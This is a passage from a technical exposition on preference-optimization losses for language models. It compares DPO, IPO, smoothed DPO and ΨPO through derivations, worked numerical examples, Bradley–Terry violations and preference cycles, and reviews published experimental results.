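The second term has weight 1 − q. The logistic loss with these weights is smallest when z equals the log-odds of q, so the transformation is

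Ψ(p) = logit( ε + (1 − 2ε)p )

This Ψ is increasing and bounded. Its maximum is log((1−ε)/ε) at p = 1, and its minimum is the negative of that at p = 0. For ε = 0.1, these limits are ±log 9, or ±2.20. In the two-response example with unanimous raters, y1 now gets a probability of σ(2.20/τ), which is 55 percent at τ = 10 and 90 percent at τ = 1.

| Transformation | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 1 |
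|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 1.386 | 4.595 | 6.907 | ∞ |
| Smoothed logit, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 1.046 | 2.111 | 2.188 | 2.197 |
| Smoothed logit, ε = 0.378 | 0 | 0.296 | 0.490 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Identity minus 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

With heavy smoothing, q stays near one half, where the logit is almost a straight line, so the last two rows are nearly the same. Increasing the smoothing rate ε makes the logit behave more like the identity.

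The value 0.378 comes from *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes preference training as classification. It treats IPO as equivalent to a squared loss on the log-odds, with soft labels of 0.622 for the winner and 0.378 for the loser. It concludes that IPO preserves the KL penalty "merely because it employs soft classification labels", and that the smoothed logistic loss also preserves it. The table supports this conclusion for the case of two responses. Unanimity is a problem for unbounded transformations, and the identity is only one of many bounded ones.

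With three or more responses, smoothed DPO and this Ψ are no longer exactly equivalent, even when Bradley–Terry holds. For the earlier responses U, V and W, with rewards 3, 1 and 0, smoothing at ε = 0.1 gives target margins of 1.42 for U over V, 0.78 for V over W and 1.83 for U over W. The first two add up to 2.19, not 1.83, so no set of scores satisfies all three targets, and smoothed DPO can only approximate them.

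Smoothing also weakens preferences that were never a problem, as the column for p = 0.8 shows. And if annotators really do flip labels at rate ε, the observed frequencies already contain the flips, and smoothing applies them a second time. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) points out that flipped labels change the log-odds and uses a corrected loss that restores the original ones:

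(1 − ε) · log(1 + exp(−z)) − ε · log(1 + exp(z))

Averaged over many flipped labels, this loss is proportional to the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. But on a pair with only one label, it decreases without limit as z grows, and the magnitude of its slope never falls below ε. Correcting the bias therefore removes the cap and makes the single-label case worse than under plain DPO.

### Evidence from language models

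The proofs and the three-response experiments give each response its own parameter. In a language model, all responses share parameters, which can reduce the problem by pooling labels. If ten comparisons are so similar that the model gives them the same margin, and eight labels agree, the DPO loss is smallest at a margin of log 4, just as if ten raters had judged a single pair. Pooling fails when the model can fit every label separately. Fisch and colleagues consider that realistic, since a model may have billions of parameters and be trained on far fewer comparisons.

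Sharing can itself also make the winner less likely, as Fisch and colleagues show with a model that chooses each word independently. Suppose the vocabulary is "it", "is", "warm" and "cold", the winner is "it is warm", the loser is "it is cold", and all words start out equally likely. DPO raises the weight of "warm" and lowers the weight of "cold" by the same amount, and leaves the other two weights unchanged. By the time the winner is about 400 times as likely as the loser, its own probability has fallen from 1.6 to 0.2 percent, and "warm warm warm" has a probability of 75 percent. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1 would stop training with the winner at 2.0 percent, slightly above its starting point. At τ = 0.1, the capped margin still allows a log-ratio of 22, and the winner's probability falls almost to zero.

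Asadi and colleagues argue that a similar collapse in real language models, which several groups had reported, does not depend on infinite margins. The loss fixes only the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities. In their example, the best ratio is 20, so probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 fit perfectly, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 instead of 0.00005, which would make the ratio 5.) They add a constraint that stops both probabilities from moving in the same direction. In tests on two standard datasets, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, the constrained method scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of answer quality. This is evidence that collapse matters in practice, but it is little evidence about the role of unanimity, because a bounded Ψ also leaves the individual probabilities free to change together.

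*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO-type methods converge to degenerate solutions, but in a controlled environment with known preferences. The most direct comparison on language models is still by Fisch and colleagues (2024), who used a dataset of helpfulness judgments to compare DPO with the distilled version, which has finite targets. An AI judge preferred the DPO model's responses to the starting model's 64.2 percent of the time, and preferred the distilled model's responses to the starting model's 65.6 percent of the time. Head to head, the DPO and distilled models each won 48.2 percent of comparisons. The gap should have been much larger if infinite targets had ruined the DPO model.

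Distillation did help when the training labels were biased. Fisch and colleagues built sets of 30,000 summary comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time. When it won half the time or less, distillation beat both DPO and IPO. IPO's transformation is bounded, so unbounded log-odds cannot explain the whole advantage. Fisch and colleagues also selected models on validation data, so the results apply to training stopped at a good point, not to training run to convergence.

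Wills and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that DPO and similar methods often only modestly improve how accurately a model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones. A model at the degenerate optimum would rank every training pair correctly, so these modest gains suggest that ordinary training ends well short of it. However, a model can also fit its training pairs and still rank new ones poorly.

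## The identity and learning from single labels: the IPO loss

Many transformations are bounded, but the identity is the only one, up to scale and offset, for which a single binary label can replace the unknown preference probability. IPO uses this property to train a policy on single comparisons, without a reward model, reinforcement learning or the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### From the closed form to a squared loss

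Let s(y) = log( π(y)/πref(y) ) be the log-ratio of a response, and let h(y, y') = s(y) − s(y') be the gap between two log-ratios. The margin z of the earlier sections is τ times this gap for the winner and the loser. With the identity, g(y) is the average win rate of y, and the exact solution of the ΨPO objective satisfies one equation for every pair:

h(y, y') = ( g(y) − g(y') ) / τ

Azar and colleagues turn these equations into a loss by squaring the error and averaging over pairs drawn from μ:

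L(π) = E[ ( h(y, y') − (g(y) − g(y'))/τ )² ]

The loss is zero at π∗ and provably has no other minimum, local or global. L is a convex quadratic function of the values s(y) and is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to all of them. Two different policies cannot differ by such a constant, because each policy's probabilities must sum to one. The proof assumes that every response has its own parameter, so it does not guarantee that training a neural network will find the minimum.

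L still contains average win rates, which nobody observes. A dataset contains labels. Let I be 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 if the rater prefers y'. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with the label:

E[ ( h(y, y') − I/τ )² ]

For any one pair this replacement looks wrong. If 80 percent of raters prefer A to B, and μ is uniform over the two, the label has a mean of 0.8, while the average win rates differ by only 0.3. The two losses agree only after averaging over pairs. Both contain the same h² term, and the terms without h do not depend on the policy, so only the products with h matter. For the label, that product is

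E[ h·I ] = E[ s(y)·g(y) ] − E[ s(y')·(1 − g(y')) ] = E[ s(y)·(2g(y) − 1) ]

The first equality holds because the average label for a given y is g(y), while for a given y' it is 1 − g(y'), since I = 1 means that y' lost. The second holds because y and y' come from the same distribution. For the difference in win rates, the product is

E[ h·(g(y) − g(y')) ] = 2E[ s(y)·g(y) ] − 2E[ s(y) ]·E[ g(y) ]

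Every comparison has one winner, so g has a mean of 1/2, and the right-hand side is again E[ s(y)·(2g(y) − 1) ]. The two losses differ by a constant, so they have the same minimizer.

Each comparison can enter the loss in both orders, once with the winner first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. Writing h for the gap between winner and loser, the average of the two terms is

½[ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²)

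Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, the average of ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )² over the dataset. Training pulls each winner's gap over its loser, h(y_w, y_l), towards 1/(2τ). At τ = 1 the target is 0.5, and reaching it multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by 1.65 relative to the reference. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the factor is 148.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes this uniform target because it strengthens the training signal on hard pairs, whose true reward difference is small, and weakens it on easy ones. But the target applies to each label, and a pair's labels can disagree. If a fraction p of them favor y, the loss is minimized at a gap of (p − ½)/τ, so eight labels out of ten give 0.3/τ and ten out of ten give 0.5/τ. The criticism applies when each pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit each label separately. A pair that would split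 raters 51 to 49 then gets a gap of the same size as one that would split them 99 to 1. The gap is finite, unlike DPO's, but it no longer reflects how strong the preference is.

### What the derivation assumes about the data

The derivation requires both responses to be drawn independently from μ. Suppose a dataset compares A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C. Raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.6, and they split evenly between A and C. The IPO loss can fit both observed pairs exactly, so the gap between A and C is 0.1/τ + 0.1/τ. At τ = 0.1, the odds of A against C grow by a factor of 7.4. Independent draws with the same frequencies (a quarter A, half B, a quarter C) would give average win rates of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and the odds would grow by a factor of only 2.7. If 90 percent of raters preferred C to A, independent draws would lead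 IPO to rank C first, but the loss on this dataset would not change and its solution would still rank A first.

The derivation also needs μ and πref to have the same support, meaning that they can produce the same responses. If μ produces a response that πref cannot, that response's log-ratio is undefined. A language model gives every response some probability, so in practice the bigger problem is a response that μ never produces. The IPO loss leaves that response's probability undetermined, as with the uncompared response yc in the previous section. The correct probability depends on how often the response would beat the others, which no label in the dataset measures.

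When both conditions hold, the minimizer is a closed-form function of the preferences and μ. Chen and colleagues use this function to find when the choice of μ is harmless. They call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ordered so that, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive. For strongly transitive preferences, a policy trained with IPO from a uniform reference follows that order under every μ. Without strong transitivity, no fixed μ is guaranteed to rank first a response that beats every other by majority, although for any given table of preferences some μ does.

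Even when μ doesn't change how the policy ranks responses, it affects how concentrated the policy becomes. In the earlier example with responses U, V and W, the identity gave U a lower probability when every opponent was W, the worst response, than when every opponent was U itself. This is because U and V both beat W easily, so comparisons with W do little to separate them. Chen and colleagues prove that moving μ towards better responses widens the gap between two responses whenever the better one's advantage is concentrated against strong opponents. The effect can compound if a developer keeps collecting comparisons from the latest model. Chen and colleagues also show that, under strongly transitive preferences, aggressive updates of this kind can collapse the policy onto a few responses.

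### Why a single label gives only the identity

A label has a mean of p, so it is an unbiased estimate of p. Applying a transformation to the label does not give an unbiased estimate of Ψ(p), because the label takes only two values. For any Ψ that is finite at 0 and 1, the average is

E[ Ψ(I) ] = (1 − p)·Ψ(0) + p·Ψ(1) = Ψ(0) + ( Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) )·p

This is a straight line in p, so it is the identity shifted and rescaled, and the values of Ψ between 0 and 1 have no effect. For example, the smoothed logit with ε = 0.1 from the previous section equals −2.20 at 0 and 2.20 at 1. If 80 percent of raters prefer y, applying it to single labels gives an average of 1.32, while applying it to the 80 percent preference rate gives 1.05. For the ordinary logit, Ψ(0) and Ψ(1) are infinite, so the regression has no finite target. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*,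 likewise note that IPO's single-label form depends on its particular reward and will not generally hold for others.

Repeated labels on the same pair allow unbiased estimates of some nonlinear choices of Ψ. Two independent labels both favor y with probability p², so the fraction of times both favor y is an unbiased estimate of Ψ(p) = p². In general, n labels give unbiased estimates of polynomials in p up to degree n. The logarithm and the logit are not polynomials, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of them, although the bias shrinks as the number grows.

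A developer can also train a preference model to predict p from two responses. Zhang and Ranganath suggest applying Ψ to its predictions and averaging over sampled opponents, or training another model to predict that average directly. Errors in the predictions do not cancel when Ψ is curved. Suppose the true probability is 0.94 and the model is equally likely to predict 0.90 or 0.98. Its predictions are right on average, but their log-odds average 3.04 instead of 2.75.

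DPO recovers the ΨPO solution for the logit under Bradley–Terry, even though it trains on single labels. Bradley–Terry assumes that all preferences come from one reward per response, so labels on other pairs provide information about a given pair's log-odds that would otherwise require repeated labels on that pair. When this assumption fails and there are more than two responses, the minimizer of the DPO loss is in general no longer the ΨPO solution for the logit.

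The pairwise regression would not work for the logarithm even with exact preference probabilities. The step from win rates to labels relied on a win for y being a loss of the same size for y', which requires Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) to be constant. This is true of the identity and the logit but not the logarithm. Regressing h on log p(y ≻ y')/τ, with each pair in both orders, gives each response a log-ratio of half its average log-odds divided by τ, up to a constant. The logit gives the same policy at twice the regularization strength.

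### Ratios, probabilities and win rates

Azar and colleagues write that IPO, unlike DPO, "always regularizes its solution towards πref". In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) object that IPO's loss, like DPO's, fixes only the ratio between two probabilities.

Suppose a dataset has one comparison for a prompt, the reference gives the winner and loser a probability of 1 percent each, and τ = 0.5, so the target gap is 1. The IPO loss is zero for a policy that gives them 1.46 and 0.54 percent. It is also zero for a policy that gives them 73 and 27 percent and leaves almost nothing for other responses. If the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.002 for the first policy and about 4 for the second.

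The uniqueness theorem rules this out only if μ covers every response, because the probabilities of the covered responses then sum to one and cannot all grow together. Jiang and colleagues object that real data almost never provide enough constraints, which is surely right for language models. Their objection is about coverage, so it is not a reason to prefer another Ψ. Their method adds a term that raises the probability of individual responses, but only those in the supervised fine-tuning data.

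Full coverage still leaves a difference between the loss and the objective. Since log(π(y)/π∗(y)) equals s(y) − g(y)/τ plus a constant, the loss L has a compact form:

L(π) = 2 · Var[ log( π(y)/π∗(y) ) ], with y drawn from μ

The ΨPO objective falls short of its maximum by τ·KL(π ‖ π∗), which is τ times the mean of the same logarithm, log(π(y)/π∗(y)), over responses y drawn from the policy π. The loss and the objective both reach their best value at π∗. At any other policy, the loss weights each response by how often it appears in the data, while the objective weights it by how often the policy produces it.

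For example, suppose responses G and O each have a probability of 49.95 percent under both μ and πref, and a bad response W has 0.1 percent. Raters prefer G to O with probability 0.6 and prefer either one to W with probability 0.9, and τ = 0.1. At the reference policy, L is 0.53 and the average win rate is 0.50. A policy that has the correct ratio of G to O but produces W 30 percent of the time has a lower L, 0.21, because W hardly ever appears in the data. However, its average win rate is only 0.40. It is also further from the reference, so it is worse on both parts of the objective.

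Zhang and Ranganath found this mismatch in DPO, and they extend the argument to direct alignment losses in general, including IPO. Fresh comparisons from the current model would correct the weighting but would not remove the problem entirely, because the quantity inside the average also depends on the policy's own log-ratios, so it is not a fixed function of the preference probability. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by measured win rate instead of by loss.

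Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for typical neural networks, a loss close to the best achievable does not guarantee that the model ranks pairs correctly. Their proof uses a pair of near-synonyms to which every model in the class gives almost equal scores. A model that scores everything equally then has nearly the best loss but counts as ranking the pair wrongly. This is a worst case, and confusing two near-synonyms does a user little harm. In their analysis of models with limited capacity, IPO's squared loss guarantees more ranking accuracy than DPO's logistic loss.

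Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that IPO and DPO share a limitation. When the reference policy already matches the proportions of raters' preferences on some prompts but not on others, any improvement from minimizing either loss on the poorly matched prompts comes with worse performance on the well-matched ones. IPO's exact solution shows why. If 80 percent of raters prefer A and the reference already gives A a probability of 80 percent, IPO at τ = 1 raises it to 84 percent. This is harmful if the goal is to match raters' proportions, but a developer who wants the response most people prefer would welcome it.

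### IPO and DPO on language models

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four responses and left language models to future work. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) later compared eight preference losses under one protocol in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Each run started from a fine-tuned model, and for each method they searched over at least six regularization strengths (which they call β) and several learning rates. They trained the models either to summarize Reddit posts or to follow instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4o judged 500 summaries against reference summaries, and they scored the instruction-following models on two automated benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

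| Measure | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B, win rate | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Best strength for summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Best strength for Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The difference on summaries is one prompt out of 500, and the difference on Arena-Hard is far smaller than the confidence intervals, which extend nearly two points either way. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of the eight methods, 24.5 percent, but SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, led on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that it matters more whether a loss compares the two responses, as DPO and IPO both do, or scores each one separately.

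The tuned strengths may explain why the two methods performed so similarly. At 0.001, IPO's target gap is 500. If training on the 8-billion-parameter model has moved a pair's gap to 50, the gradient of the IPO loss with respect to the gap is still 90 percent of its initial size, and for DPO at 0.003 it is 93 percent. Both losses are almost linear over that range, and the Adam optimizer largely removes any constant factor between them. If gaps stay in this range, the two runs make nearly the same updates, and the shape of Ψ has little effect. With the summarization settings, the losses differ at smaller gaps. At a gap of 50, the gradient would be 50 percent of its initial size for IPO and 15 percent for DPO. But that task was easy enough for seven of the eight methods to win more than 90 percent of comparisons.

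These results therefore provide little evidence about the case Azar and colleagues designed IPO for, which is long training on labels that look unanimous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels and for training over several epochs, because DPO "degrades after epoch 1". Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on the preferences for only one epoch in their main comparison, so they did not test that advice.

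Differences in setup can affect scores more than the choice between DPO and IPO. In *ConfPO* (2025), IPO scored 17.8 on Arena-Hard when training began from the base version of Llama 3 8B and 30.5 when it began from the instruction-tuned version. ORPO, which compares odds instead of ratios to a reference, scored 10.8 and 25.8 in the same two settings. Tuning a method that was previously left untuned can also reverse a ranking. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage and a tunable strength, it scored 20.9 on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above IPO.

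### Summing or averaging over tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The derivation of IPO uses this sum, as did Gorbatovski and colleagues for both DPO and IPO. Some implementations instead divide the sum by the number of tokens. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Azar, study this average in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) because responses vary in length.

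Averaging over tokens instead of summing changes the effect of a given regularization strength. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets the strength to 0.1 in sample IPO code for TRL, a training library, which gives a target gap of 5. That is the gap for the whole response if the code sums, but the gap per token if it averages. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the averaged target is equivalent to a total gap of 500, the same as a strength of 0.001 with sums. Copying a strength between the two kinds of code can therefore change the regularization a hundredfold. Gorbatovski and colleagues included 0.1 in their search with sums, and it was never the best strength for IPO. For DPO, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compensates for averaging by multiplying the strength by a reference length, which makes the averaged and summed versions match exactly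 when both responses have that length.

No single multiplier works when lengths vary. The argument that replaces win rates with labels still holds for averaged log-ratios, so with full coverage the averaged IPO loss has the solution

π(y) = πref(y) · exp( |y| · (g(y) − k)/τ )

where |y| is the number of tokens and the constant k makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response in effect has its own regularization strength, τ/|y|. Suppose k = 0.5, τ = 10 and two responses both have an average win rate of 0.6. Training multiplies the probability of a 100-token response by 2.7 and that of a 200-token response by 7.4, although raters like them equally. Below k the effect reverses, and training suppresses long responses more than short ones. Only when all responses have the same length does the averaged loss still give the ΨPO solution for the identity.

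## A preference cycle among four responses: what each objective picks when Bradley–Terry fails

RLHF and DPO match ΨPO with the logit only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they don't, ΨPO with the logit scores a response by its average log-odds of being preferred, while RLHF and DPO score it by its reward in the maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit to the comparisons. The two scores can favor different responses.

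### Cycles, sums that do not add up, and mixed groups

Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so they sum to zero around any loop. Preferences can break this rule in several ways.

The most obvious way for Bradley–Terry to fail is a preference cycle. Suppose three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for tone, and a rater prefers whichever response is better on two of the three criteria. The rater then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) uses this kind of example to explain why language models acting as judges contradict themselves. It adds that small errors in comparing nearly equal responses can also build up into a cycle.

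A population can have cyclic preferences even if every rater is consistent. If we replace the three criteria with three equal groups of raters, each holding one of those rankings, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, and the log-odds around the loop sum to 3 log 2, or 2.08, instead of zero. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if labelers' rankings are uniformly random, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But labelers with uniformly random rankings have no shared preferences, so we can infer little from this result about responses that clearly differ in quality.

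Preferences can also be transitive and still violate Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.9. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C with probability 0.988. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits a table of preferences into a linear part, made of score differences, and a cyclic part. The model fails whenever the cyclic part is nonzero, but preferences become intransitive only when it dominates. In log-odds, the example's linear part gives A a lead of 1.46 over B and 2.93 over C, while the cyclic part is only 0.73 on each pair.

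Finally, a mixture of groups can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each group obeys it. Suppose half of the raters assign rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to A, B and C, and the other half cannot tell the responses apart. Overall, A beats B with probability 0.690, and B beats C with the same probability. Under Bradley–Terry, A should then beat C with probability 0.833, but the mixture gives 0.741. The example breaks the assumption, listed in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), that all annotators' errors have the same scale. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unrecorded differences between raters "hidden context". Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise labels cannot identify the groups. Identifying them takes rankings of three or more responses.

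Whether Bradley–Terry holds also depends on how developers build the dataset. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that it holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A response's reward is then the log of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. A developer who takes winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one therefore satisfies Bradley–Terry by design. Creating each winner by editing the loser breaks the independence, which Pukdee and colleagues regard as a warning sign.

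### How often real preferences violate the model

The largest test with human raters uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two language models' answers. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested whether Bradley–Terry could have generated the Arena votes on 129 models, and did the same for seven datasets from games such as chess, Go and tennis. Their method adds extra features, estimated from separate data, to a Bradley–Terry regression. If Bradley–Terry holds, these features can improve the predictions only by chance. They rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for the Arena votes.

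A dataset that large can expose very small deviations. On the Arena votes, the Elo system, which updates one score per model after each vote, had an average prediction loss of 0.6607. The loss was 0.6619 for a method that tracks every pair separately, and it would be 0.693 for guessing 50 percent every time. So the violation was real, but methods that could represent it did not predict the votes any better.

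The Arena test also compares models across many prompts, whereas ΨPO needs preferences between responses to the same prompt. Pooling prompts can by itself create a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) sorts Arena prompts into 30 clusters and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each, to simulate language models whose relative strengths vary by topic. Votes pooled across the simulated clusters would generally violate Bradley–Terry, even though every cluster obeys it.

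*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether language models' own preferences meet a weaker condition than Bradley–Terry. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models violated this condition in nearly all the tests, and sampling noise could not explain the violations. This result matters for developers who replace human raters with a model, but it does not show that people are equally inconsistent.

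There is less evidence on people's preferences among several responses to one prompt. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs cycles from UltraFeedback by letting a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, decide each pair. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 examples show that real ratings can be combined into cycles, but not how often raters produce cycles. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that Bradley–Terry reward models assign similar reward gaps to pairs on which annotators agree and pairs on which they disagree, even after training on every annotator's label. Fitted gaps are therefore a poor guide to how likely raters are to prefer one response over another, though imperfect training could cause this even if Bradley–Terry were true.

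### Three scores as three approximations

Average win rate, average log-odds and fitted reward all rank responses in the same order when Bradley–Terry holds. If it fails, no set of scores can reproduce every preference, and each of the three best approximates the preferences under a different measure of error.

Let p_ij be the probability that response i beats response j, and let s_i be the score of response i. Suppose both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from μ. Each score minimizes the average error in the last column.

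| Score | Objective that uses it | Error on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | ΨPO with the identity, IPO | ( p_ij − ½ − (s_i − s_j) )² |
| Average log-odds | ΨPO with the logit | ( logit(p_ij) − (s_i − s_j) )² |
| Bradley–Terry fit | RLHF, DPO | KL( p_ij ‖ σ(s_i − s_j) ) |

The second row is a least-squares projection. It replaces the table of log-odds with the nearest table that consists of score differences. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

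Σ_j μ_j · ( logit(p_ij) − s_i + s_j ) = 0

The μ_j sum to one, so s_i equals the average log-odds of response i plus a constant. Replacing the log-odds with p_ij − ½ in the same steps gives the average win rate. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank language models without assuming Bradley–Terry, using the log-odds projection with all pairs weighted equally. They offer the average win rate as a separate score and write that no single ranking method is best on every criterion.

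The third row comes from a theorem by Pukdee and colleagues. The logistic loss on a pair, averaged over raters, is the cross-entropy between the raters' probability p and the fitted probability q. Cross-entropy is the entropy of p, which does not depend on the scores, plus the KL divergence

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1−p)/(1−q) )

Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes this divergence averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. DPO fits the same scores through the policy, since it reaches the same policy as RLHF whenever the fitted scores are finite.

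More data brings the scores closer to this projection but does not remove the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues showed this on 16 synthetic items with two datasets that had the same projection, one that followed Bradley–Terry and one that did not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned rewards fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the first dataset and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the second. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second.

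### Why the fit follows win rates

Although the fit uses the logistic function, it ranks responses by average win rate. To see why, set the derivative of the average loss with respect to s_i to zero:

Σ_j μ_j · σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j μ_j · p_ij

The right-hand side is response i's average win rate, and the left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for it. Given the opponents' scores, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of s_i for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher fitted reward.

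When μ is uniform, every pair is equally frequent and this ranking is the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how many pairwise votes they win. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves this for uniformly sampled pairs, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof to argue that RLHF acts as a Borda count. Mohri and Zhong cite a 2026 analysis that reaches the same conclusion about DPO.

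The theorem depends on how pairs are sampled. In the earlier dataset, which compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, the fit and IPO both rank A above C even if 90 percent of raters prefer C to A. The estimation method also matters. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies scores computed from a Markov chain instead of by maximum likelihood. For n items, a deviation of order 1/√n from the model is enough to make the ranking by those scores differ from the Borda ranking.

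The derivatives also show that one lopsided pair can pull on a score much more strongly in the log-odds projection than in the fit. A pair's pull in the fit is p_ij − σ(s_i − s_j), whose absolute value cannot exceed 1, while its pull in the projection contains logit(p_ij), which is unbounded. A near-certain preference can therefore dominate the average log-odds while barely changing the fitted rewards.

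### A cycle with a clear winner

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on four responses with the preferences below. Each entry is the probability that raters prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first three responses form a cycle in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1. The log-odds of these three preferences are 4.60, 1.10 and 1.10, which sum to 6.79. Under Bradley–Terry they would sum to zero, so these preferences are far from Bradley–Terry. Differences in average log-odds account for only 36 percent of the sum of squared log-odds over the six pairs. The fourth response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others. The two-player game discussed later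 also selects it.

With μ and πref both uniform, the scores and the exact policies at τ = 0.1 are as follows.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.498 | 0.378 | 0.438 | 0.688 |
| Average log-odds | 0.60 | −1.15 | −0.27 | 0.82 |
| Bradley–Terry fit | −0.02 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.83 |
| Policy, identity (IPO) | 0.117 | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.783 |
| Policy, logit ΨPO | 0.096 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.904 |
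| Policy, RLHF and DPO | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 |

All three objectives choose y4 and rank the others y1, y3, y2. The lead of y4 over y1 is 0.85 in the fit but only 0.22 in average log-odds, because y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99, which greatly raises y1's average.

The Bradley–Terry fit reverses two of the three preferences in the cycle and weakens the third. Its rewards imply that y3 beats y2 and y1 beats y3, each with probability 0.56, although three quarters of raters prefer the opposite in both cases. They also imply that y1 beats y2 with probability 0.63 instead of 0.99. The order y1, y2, y3 would contradict only one majority, but the fit matches average win rates rather than minimizing the number of contradicted majorities.

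The fitted rewards are also close to the win rates after subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 4, which gives −0.01, −0.49, −0.25 and 0.75. IPO at τ = 0.25 and DPO at τ = 1 therefore give similar probabilities to all four responses, with y4 getting 47 percent under IPO and 50 percent under DPO. On these preferences, DPO behaves much more like IPO than like ΨPO with the logit, which at τ = 1 gives 44 percent to y4 and 35 percent to y1.

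In Azar and colleagues' experiment at τ = 0.1, by contrast, IPO picks y4 but DPO picks y1, which they attribute to y1 beating y2 with probability 0.99. The exact solutions do not reproduce this difference. DPO's solution gives y4 more than 99.9 percent of the probability, and even ΨPO with the logit gives it 90 percent. Changing μ would not produce the reported split either. If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from μ, DPO and IPO rank responses by the same average win rates, so with a uniform reference both give the same response the highest probability at every τ.

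The paper also reports that strong regularization keeps IPO, but not DPO, near the reference policy on this problem. The exact DPO solution again differs from the reported result, and it also stays near the reference policy. No preference in the table is unanimous, so the fitted rewards are finite, and at τ = 10 DPO gives each response a probability between 23 and 28 percent. The experiment is therefore not evidence that DPO's objective favors y1 or that τ has no effect on its solution for these preferences.

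### Where the logit switches

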